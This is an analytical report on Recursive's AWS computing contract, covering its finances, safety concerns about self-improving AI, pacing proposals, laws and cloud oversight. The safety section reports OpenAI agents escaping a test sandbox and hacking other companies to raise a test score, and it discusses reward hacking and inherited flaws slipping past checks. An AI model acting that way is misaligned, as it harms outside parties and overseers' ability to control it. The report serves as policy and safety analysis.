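AWS does not need Recursive's money. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* that AWS's backlog of signed contracts was $496 billion at the end of June 2026. The backlog grew by $82 billion over the next three months, equal to 200 contracts the size of Recursive's.

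AWS is more likely attracted by the chance to win the larger contracts that Socher expects Recursive to sign later. Moving to another cloud takes work once a company has built its software and stored its data on AWS, and developing infrastructure together would make moving harder. AWS therefore has a good chance of getting the next contract if Recursive grows.

The Next Web suggests that AWS also wants a well-known customer it can show to other AI labs. According to Haranas, AWS is still the largest cloud company, with 28% of the market in early 2026, compared with 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. But Ineffable, one of Recursive's closest rivals, chose Google as its cloud provider. Publicity may be part of why Amazon announced a contract this small with a press release and a quotation from the head of its start-up business.

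AWS also has reason to want more AI customers of any size, because two companies account for much of its backlog. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed deals worth $248 billion with Amazon. That equals about 43% of AWS's September backlog, though their actual share is somewhat lower because AWS has already delivered some of the computing covered by those deals. Recursive is far too small to change this dependence, but a few dozen start-ups might if they grew quickly.

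The joint engineering work could be worth more to AWS than the rent. Recursive's system is good at speeding up programs for Nvidia's GPUs, and a shortage of software is one of the main obstacles to using Amazon's Trainium chips. If the system could speed up Trainium programs too, AWS could offer the faster programs to other customers. Amazon has not said that the project includes this.

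## Can Recursive afford this deal and larger ones?

Recursive can pay for the AWS deal out of the $650 million it raised in May, probably for at least three years. It could not pay for a second deal of the same size without raising more money, and Socher expects to sign bigger ones.

Socher told TechCrunch that, over the next few years, the AWS contract was "likely going to be one of the smallest compute deals" for the company, The Next Web reports. The Next Web's own summary put this hedged forecast more strongly, writing that Recursive calls this "the smallest such deal it will sign", but Socher's wording allows for some smaller contracts.

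Even the hedged version, "one of the smallest," would be true only if Recursive signs at least two larger deals. That would take its total commitments past $1.2 billion, almost twice what it has raised. By early December 2026 it had announced no further computing deals or funding rounds, but only four months had passed, and Socher was talking about several years.

### How long the cash would last

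If the whole $410 million comes from the May round, Recursive has $240 million left for everything else. How long that lasts depends mostly on hiring. A rough estimate of the company's runway, meaning how long it can keep paying its costs from the cash it has, needs these assumptions:

- Recursive had the full $650 million at the start of August 2026, and gets no revenue or new investment.
- It pays AWS in equal yearly amounts, which would be $137 million over three years or $82 million over five.
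- Each employee costs $600,000 a year in cash.
- Everything else costs $10 million a year.

The pay figure is a guess based on other companies' job adverts. The job board listing Prime Intellect's *Research Engineer* (2026) gives a median salary of $300,000 for that job, from 89 disclosed salaries. A San Francisco start-up advertising through Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, offers a founding research engineer $275,000 to $315,000 plus a bonus and shares. Doubling the median allows for bonuses, taxes, benefits, offices and better-paid senior staff. Famous researchers can earn far more, but start-ups provide much of that pay in shares, which use no cash.

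The table compares a company that stays at 25 people with one that averages 50 in the first year, 100 in the second and 200 from the third.

| Staff | Contract length | Cash when the contract ends | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 3 years | $165 million left | after 4 years, if it keeps renting at the same rate |
| 25 throughout | 5 years | $115 million left | after 6 years, if it keeps renting at the same rate |
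| Growing to 200 | 3 years | nothing left | after 3 years |
| Growing to 200 | 5 years | $260 million short | after 3 years and 9 months |

With 25 people, Recursive can comfortably afford the deal. At 3% interest, the unspent cash would earn about $17 million in the first year, more than the whole payroll. But the $10 million for other costs may be too low. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in November. If each of the 25 people used as much, and Recursive bought it outside the AWS contract, that alone would cost about $15 million a year.

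If Recursive hires quickly, spreading the payments over five years instead of three makes its cash last nine months longer, but the company still owes AWS about $100 million when the cash runs out. Under the three-year contract, the cash runs out at the same time as the company's obligations to AWS end.

Paying more up front would barely change how long Recursive's money lasts. If half of the $410 million fell due in the first year, a fast-growing Recursive on a three-year contract would have $405 million after 12 months instead of $473 million. It would still run out of money after three years, because the total bill is the same. On a five-year contract, it would run out about two months sooner. The main drawback of paying early is that Recursive could not put the money into a different plan if the first year's research disappointed.

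A second contract would strain Recursive's finances much more. If it signed another three-year, $410 million deal in mid-2027, the two contracts together would cost $170 million more than it has raised, not counting salaries. With 25 staff, its cash would run out in early 2029, and it would need another $270 million to last until both contracts had ended in mid-2030. With fast hiring, its cash would run out in late 2028, and it would need another $540 million.

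If Recursive again committed 63% of a funding round to computing, it would need to raise about $1.6 billion to cover a $1 billion contract.

### Where more money could come from

The money would most likely come from new investors. At May's valuation of $4.65 billion, Recursive could raise $540 million by selling about 10% of the company. Investors were eager in April, when the Financial Times reported that the first round might reach $1 billion, and they have since been willing to discuss much higher valuations for similar companies. Thinking Machines Lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

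The talks may not produce funding, and Thinking Machines already has paying customers. Recursive's next investors will also have more to judge than those in May, who backed a plan and a list of well-known researchers. By December, investors could look at a laptop model and three records on small benchmarks. These results are respectable for a company this young, but they don't settle whether its system can improve itself.

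Revenue is further off. Recursive had none in July, according to Forkast. The Next Web reported that month that the first usable products were due around October. Recursive met that date with Flint, but the model is free, even for companies that build it into their own products. Recursive advertises that running the model on a laptop lets programmers "avoid API fees", the charges for using a company's model over the internet. Most AI companies pay their computing bills with these fees.

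A free model can still help a company sell something else. Thinking Machines does not plan to make money from its open model, according to Fortune (2026), but it earns revenue from a separate tool for developers. Recursive has no such product. If it sold a coding service for $20 a month, it would need about 570,000 subscribers to cover $137 million a year, before paying for the computers that served them.

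Recursive might do better to sell what its system is already good at, which is making software faster. A company that rents $1 billion of GPUs a year would save nearly $50 million if Recursive made its software 5% faster, and might be willing to pay a share of that. Nvidia's report that Recursive's code made Flint 55% faster on its machines would be a decent advertisement. But selling this service would take staff away from research, and Recursive hasn't announced any such business.

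The remaining possibility is that suppliers invest in Recursive or give it credit. The evidence for investment is good. Nvidia made what Thinking Machines Lab calls a "significant investment" in it alongside their plan to deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia also took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which has no product. Safe Superintelligence says the money will let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months. Nvidia and AMD already own shares in Recursive, so either could plausibly invest again.

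Credit would be harder to get. A supplier that lets a customer pay later is making a loan, so it wants to know how the customer will repay it. Some suppliers have lent to Anthropic, but Anthropic has billions of dollars of revenue. Nothing suggests that AWS has lent to Recursive or deferred its payments. According to The Next Web, the contract is on Recursive's own balance sheet, and Recursive alone bears the cost. If Recursive borrowed money and then failed, its lenders would have a claim on its remaining money before its shareholders did.

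### Stability AI and Inflection AI

Two earlier start-ups took on very large computing costs before they had much revenue.

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022 at a valuation of about $1 billion. It trained its models on an AWS cluster of about 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Forbes reported in March 2024 that the company had been on course to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on wages and other costs in 2023, against revenue of $11 million. Forbes also reported that Stability underpaid its July 2023 AWS bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay the $7 million bill for August.

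Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. That June a group of investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future commitments. Stability survived, but with new management and much smaller ambitions. (Greycroft, which co-led Recursive's May round, was among the investors in the rescue, so it has seen at close range how such a contract can go wrong.)

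Inflection AI looks more like Recursive on paper. The company, co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman, made the chatbot Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. It said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. That is about four times as many chips as Recursive could rent for three years at $3 per GPU-hour. At around $30,000 each, a common estimate of the price at the time, the chips alone would have cost about $660 million, or half the round.

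Inflection still had money in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the company's roughly 70 employees. But Pi was earning little revenue from its roughly one million daily users, and rivals with more money kept releasing better models. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Investors got their money back with a modest profit, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

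Like Stability, Recursive rents its computing from Amazon and gives models away, but it has much more money to spare. Stability's computing for 2023 cost almost as much as it raised in its 2022 round, while Recursive's deal costs $137 million a year, or 21% of its round. Stability also had a much larger staff to pay. Recursive would get into the same trouble only if it hired quickly or signed more contracts before it had the money for them. Socher's forecast makes the second a real possibility.

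If Recursive fails in the next two years, it seems more likely to fail as Inflection did. A start-up can have plenty of chips and cash and still fall too far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for its own models to matter. A larger company might then want Recursive's researchers more than its research system. Investors could find that tolerable, but AWS would still expect payment, so any buyer would have to take over the contract or negotiate a way out of it.

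### Was it sensible to commit early?

The best reason to sign in July 2026 was that chips were hard to get. Recursive's research can't run without them, and a lab that waits for prices to fall still has to pay its researchers in the meantime. Recursive could have rented smaller amounts on demand. In October an H100 on AWS cost 15% more on demand than reserved, which is a reasonable premium for being able to stop at any time. But Recursive could not have counted on getting thousands of chips at once that way.

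Signing early may also have saved money. If Recursive locked in July's price per chip, it avoided AWS's October increase. An increase of the same percentage as the H100's would have added about $60 million to a $410 million bill.

The Next Web gives a more ambitious reason. If each round of research makes the next one better, computing bought this year is worth more than the same computing next year, because its results have longer to build on each other. This is a good argument for a system that improves itself, but by Socher's own account, Recursive did not have one yet in July. The company was paying for the chance to find out whether it could build one.

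A fixed price is less attractive when market prices fall. In November SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29%. If AWS prices fell that far after the first year of a three-year contract and Recursive's rates stayed the same, Recursive would pay about $80 million more over the remaining two years than it would at the new prices. That is more than a company of 25 people would spend in three years on everything except the AWS bill.

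The Next Web also points out that much of the system's output so far makes computing cheaper, so part of the AWS bill pays for work that lowers later bills. But if the contract sets a minimum spend, Recursive would owe AWS the same amount until the contract ended, even if the system found a way to run its experiments on half the chips. Recursive could then run twice as many experiments, which is probably what it would want anyway, but it could not make its cash last longer.

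If Recursive relied on AWS alone, an outage would stop most of its research, and AWS would have the stronger bargaining position when Recursive needed more capacity than it had agreed to buy. But Recursive could credibly threaten to take its next contract to Google Cloud, because Google Cloud shares a parent company with GV, one of Recursive's lead investors.

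## What safety concerns does the deal raise, and do any rules apply?

The main safety concern about the AWS deal is that the research it supports could pass mistakes and bad goals from one version of an AI to the next faster than about 25 people can catch them. As of early December 2026, no law in force appears to require Recursive to show that its research system is safe.

### The concern

The argument has five steps:

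1. AI agents will do most of the work of building the next AI, with few people involved.
2. AI sometimes cheats or pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and tests miss some of these cases.
3. A flawed version can pass its flaws on when it writes code, training data or tests for its successor.
4. The cycle can run faster than people can check it.
5. Flaws could therefore build up until people can no longer find or correct them.

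Recursive wants AI to improve itself with very little human involvement. Socher told the interview site Thought Economics that it could do so with "much, much less human intervention" than any other lab's methods need now.

AI agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions. On 21 July, a week before Recursive announced the AWS deal, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies. They did it to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

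Flaws can pass between versions in ordinary ways. A new model trained to imitate an earlier one, as the compressed version of Flint was, may copy its flaws along with its skills. An agent might also write a faulty test that all later versions have to pass.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how people could lose control of AI. Misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developers wanted, is rare in today's models but could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

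Building new versions faster raises the yearly risk of a serious flaw if the risk per version stays the same. Suppose each version has a 2% chance, an invented figure, of gaining a serious flaw that no later check catches. The chance of at least one such flaw is then 18% after 10 versions and 64% after 50. A company would take 50 years to reach 64% if it built one version a year, but only about four years if it built one a month.

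Checking is already difficult at larger companies. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its models wrote most of the code. It now uses an automated reviewer, but that would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Recursive could produce far more work than its staff can read. If the contract pays for 5,200 GPUs and each ran five-minute NanoChat experiments nonstop, the system would complete 1.5 million a day, or 60,000 per employee. In practice it will run fewer, larger experiments, but programs will still have to do most of the checking, which makes reward hacking possible.

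### Objections

The best objection is that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement yet. Socher said in July that Recursive's results didn't qualify, and Anthropic wrote of its own work in June, "We are not there yet." Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that people still direct the experiments at OpenAI, although AI runs them and corrects many of the problems. Scribner adds that self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, but that researchers fear it in combination with rogue agents and weak human control.

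AI may also lack the judgement to run research alone. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. In April 2026 the best model made a better suggestion than the human 64% of the time. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the gap between its models and human researchers has probably narrowed.

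Shortages of chips and electricity could slow self-improvement, which would give people more time to check each version. This limit affects Recursive more than its larger rivals because Recursive can afford far fewer chips.

AI can speed up safety research too. Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

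Even so, the price is encouraging, because one per cent of Recursive's AWS contract would pay for more than 200 such projects. Recursive has not disclosed how much of its computing it will use for safety research.

Recursive's small size is another reason to worry less. If self-improving AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably reach that level first. This makes Recursive's present system a minor risk, but it is little help in judging what Recursive might build over several years if it succeeds.

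Higgins (2026) argues in *Hyster-AI* that fears of AI escaping human control have no basis in reality, but concedes that self-improvement looks concerning "on the face of it". Conitzer (2026) is more cautious and argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If Conitzer is right, predicting with confidence that self-improvement will be safe is as hard to justify as predicting disaster.

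The concern is therefore weak for the systems Recursive runs today but much stronger for those it wants to build. The AWS contract helps pay for the attempt to build them.

### What Recursive says about safety

Amazon's press release describes Recursive as building AI that "conducts experiments on how to safely improve itself". Taken literally, this means the AI itself would work out how to make its own improvement safe. The release does not mention any tests the system must pass, or any point at which people would stop it.

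Jeff Clune, the co-founder known for open-ended algorithms, gives the fullest statement on safety in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, where he describes losing sleep over the issue for more than a decade. He also co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks and a 2020 paper on the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI. That tension applies to Recursive because an algorithm that keeps inventing surprising things is hard to test in advance.

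Clune gives three reasons for doing the work anyway. He expects the benefits of superintelligence, which could include curing diseases and ending poverty, to outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He also argues that the same methods can help make AI safer.

The case for Recursive's work depends largely on the claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. If other companies are certain to build it, Recursive would do the world little good by staying out. But if they might agree to slow down, each new competitor makes agreement harder, because one more company has to consent and let others check on it. Recursive's $650 million gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

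Rainbow Teaming is the main example of Recursive's founders using AI to make AI safer. GV describes it as one of the "continuous safety loops" they pioneered. Its search for prompts that expose a model's faults works like this:

- The program keeps a grid of prompts, sorted by the type of harm they aim at and the style of attack.
- A language model rewrites one of these prompts, and the model under test answers the new version.
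- Another model judges whether the new prompt drew out a worse answer than the old one. If it did, the new prompt takes the old one's place in the grid.
- Developers can then train the tested model to respond safely to the prompts in the grid.

Rainbow Teaming finds many more weaknesses than a few people could by hand, and it fits Recursive's approach because more computing allows more attacks. But it tests how a model responds to prompts, which is a different problem from catching a research agent that quietly weakens a test during a long project. Its judge is also a model that can make mistakes.

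In the Thought Economics interview, Socher doubts the catastrophe scenarios themselves, saying it is unclear why greater intelligence would make an AI want to kill people, especially since it would need them to maintain its servers. Socher also argues that having several superintelligences would push the risk towards zero. Any system has a limited number of weak points, and AI will make it very cheap to attack each one, so a defender can use the same AI to attack its own system first and fix whatever it finds.

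Finding a weakness is often easier than fixing it, which undercuts this argument. In one project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and people could not patch them fast enough. A vaccine against an engineered virus would take even longer to make and distribute. Socher also assumes that the defender can trust its own AI, which the concern about inherited flaws puts in doubt.

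Clune promises that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and scale up that work as the technology becomes more powerful. But Recursive does not appear to have published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a company tests for and what results would make it stop. No outside organisation appears to have published a safety test of the Eureka Machine either. Nvidia helped check Recursive's June results for reward hacks, but that check was on benchmark scores.

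A company this young may have internal rules that it hasn't published, and Flint is probably too weak to need an elaborate safety review. But Recursive released Flint's parameters for anyone to download, so it can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a serious problem. If Recursive releases a much stronger model in the same way, it will need to test that model beforehand.

### Proposals to slow or ban self-improving AI

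On the day Recursive announced the AWS deal, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including staff of venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

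The open letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Companies find it hard to slow down alone. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they stopped together. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by a single lab would only change which company leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

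The difficult part of a pause is verifying it. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and a company that secretly continued training could take the lead. A pause would also need agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to judge whether they had been met. Recursive is probably too far behind the frontier to be among the first companies in such an agreement. If left out, it could keep working while the leaders paused.

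By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would allow at most four to six such steps a year. Amodei aims these rules at frontier labs and opposes a general pause, so the rules would probably not affect Recursive at its present size.

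Two proposed bans could affect Recursive much more, though neither is law. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

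Even the narrower ban would forbid the work that Recursive was founded to do, but its effect on current work would depend on how the ban was defined. If it covered only AI that builds its successor without human involvement, Recursive could continue as it is now. If it covered any AI that helps to improve AI, it would stop work on Flint and much of the work at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code by May. The magazine Reason made a similar objection to the broader bill in November, arguing that it would criminalise AI that already exists.

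Some opponents suspect the large labs' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Exempting small companies would partly address this objection, since start-ups would avoid the cost of compliance. But it would also leave a company like Recursive unsupervised while it tried to build the most worrying kind of AI.

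Critics also focus mostly on the largest labs. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing recklessly toward recursive self-improvement (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)). Recursive has the same goal and is named after it, but critics of that goal reasonably worry more about Anthropic, which has stronger models.

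### Which laws could reach Recursive?

Under the three most relevant laws, whether a model needs supervision depends on the number of operations used to train it. Under California's and New York's laws, it also depends on the developer's revenue.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main thresholds | Effect on Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations for one model; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Probably none yet |
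| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As amended, similar to California's | Probably none yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | About 10^23 operations for basic duties; more than 10^25 for safety duties | Basic duties probably apply to Flint |

SB 53 would matter most if Recursive reached the law's thresholds. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the risk of a model it uses internally getting around human oversight. That risk is close to the main worry about the Eureka Machine. Developers below the revenue threshold but above 10^26 operations have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents to the state.

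Recursive is far from either threshold. The 5,200 GPUs in the earlier estimate would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, and this would cost $208 million, half the value of the contract. The revenue test also includes companies that control the developer, but Alphabet's revenue should not count because all the investors in May's round together bought about 14% of Recursive.

The same GPUs could reach the EU's safety threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks, for $21 million. If Recursive trained a model with that much computation and released it in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

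The EU's basic rules may already apply to Flint. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model which generates text is "general-purpose". Flint would pass that level if Recursive trained it on more than about 7 trillion tokens, which is likely for a model of its size. Because Flint is free and open, Recursive would be exempt from some of the paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Neither document would contain much information about the safety of the system that helped to build Flint.

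### Why thresholds can miss many small experiments

A threshold for each model makes sense if danger comes mainly from very large models. But Recursive could spend its entire contract on hundreds of millions of NanoChat experiments instead of training a very large model. None of the experiments would come close to a legal threshold, even if the system learned from them collectively how to build much better AI.

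Under SB 53, a developer must count the computing operations used for a model's original training and for later fine-tuning and other major changes. Repeated changes to one model would therefore add to its total. But if Recursive trained each new model from scratch with a better method, the count would restart at zero, even if the system had needed thousands of experiments to find that method.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold over time. If Recursive made training four times as efficient, a model trained with 10^26 operations could match one that used to need 4 × 10^26. Recursive's system is best at finding such savings. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

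Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI research, which would include the small experiments and the agents that run them. A threshold of $1 billion a year would miss Recursive, whose AWS contract costs about $137 million a year if it lasts three years, while one of $100 million would cover Recursive but also many companies whose AI research is harmless.

### What AWS could check

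AWS knows how much computing Recursive uses, even though the law doesn't require this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies use their position to help secure AI systems, keep records on large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off access.

A provider would first confirm the identity of anyone renting a large amount of computing. It would then check how many chips the customer used, for how long, and how much data the chips exchanged with each other, and it would report large training runs to the government. It could do much of this without reading the customer's code or data.

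AWS would find it easier to recognise one large training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data for weeks, than Recursive's research. Many small experiments, mixed with agents reading and writing text, could look like the ordinary business of a company that serves AI models to customers. AWS would still see each customer's total computing use, so a rule based on that total would be easier to apply.

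US lawmakers and officials have tried to adopt parts of this idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the department does not appear to have put the proposal into force. California's SB 1047 would have required similar checks on customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, left out the checks.

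The federal proposal might have applied to the deal if Recursive's London-registered company signed the AWS contract, because AWS would then have had a foreign customer. It would not have applied if an American company signed, although the research would be the same. Neither Amazon nor Recursive has disclosed which legal entity signed.

AWS's published acceptable-use policy bans illegal activity and attacks on other computer systems, among other things, but doesn't require customers to assess the risks of self-improving AI. A separate policy on responsible AI covers AWS's ready-made AI services, but probably not rented GPUs. The contract with Recursive may contain stricter terms that neither company has disclosed.

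AWS's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer whose activity threatens the security of AWS or anyone else. If Recursive's agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, AWS could shut off the machines running them, provided someone noticed in time.
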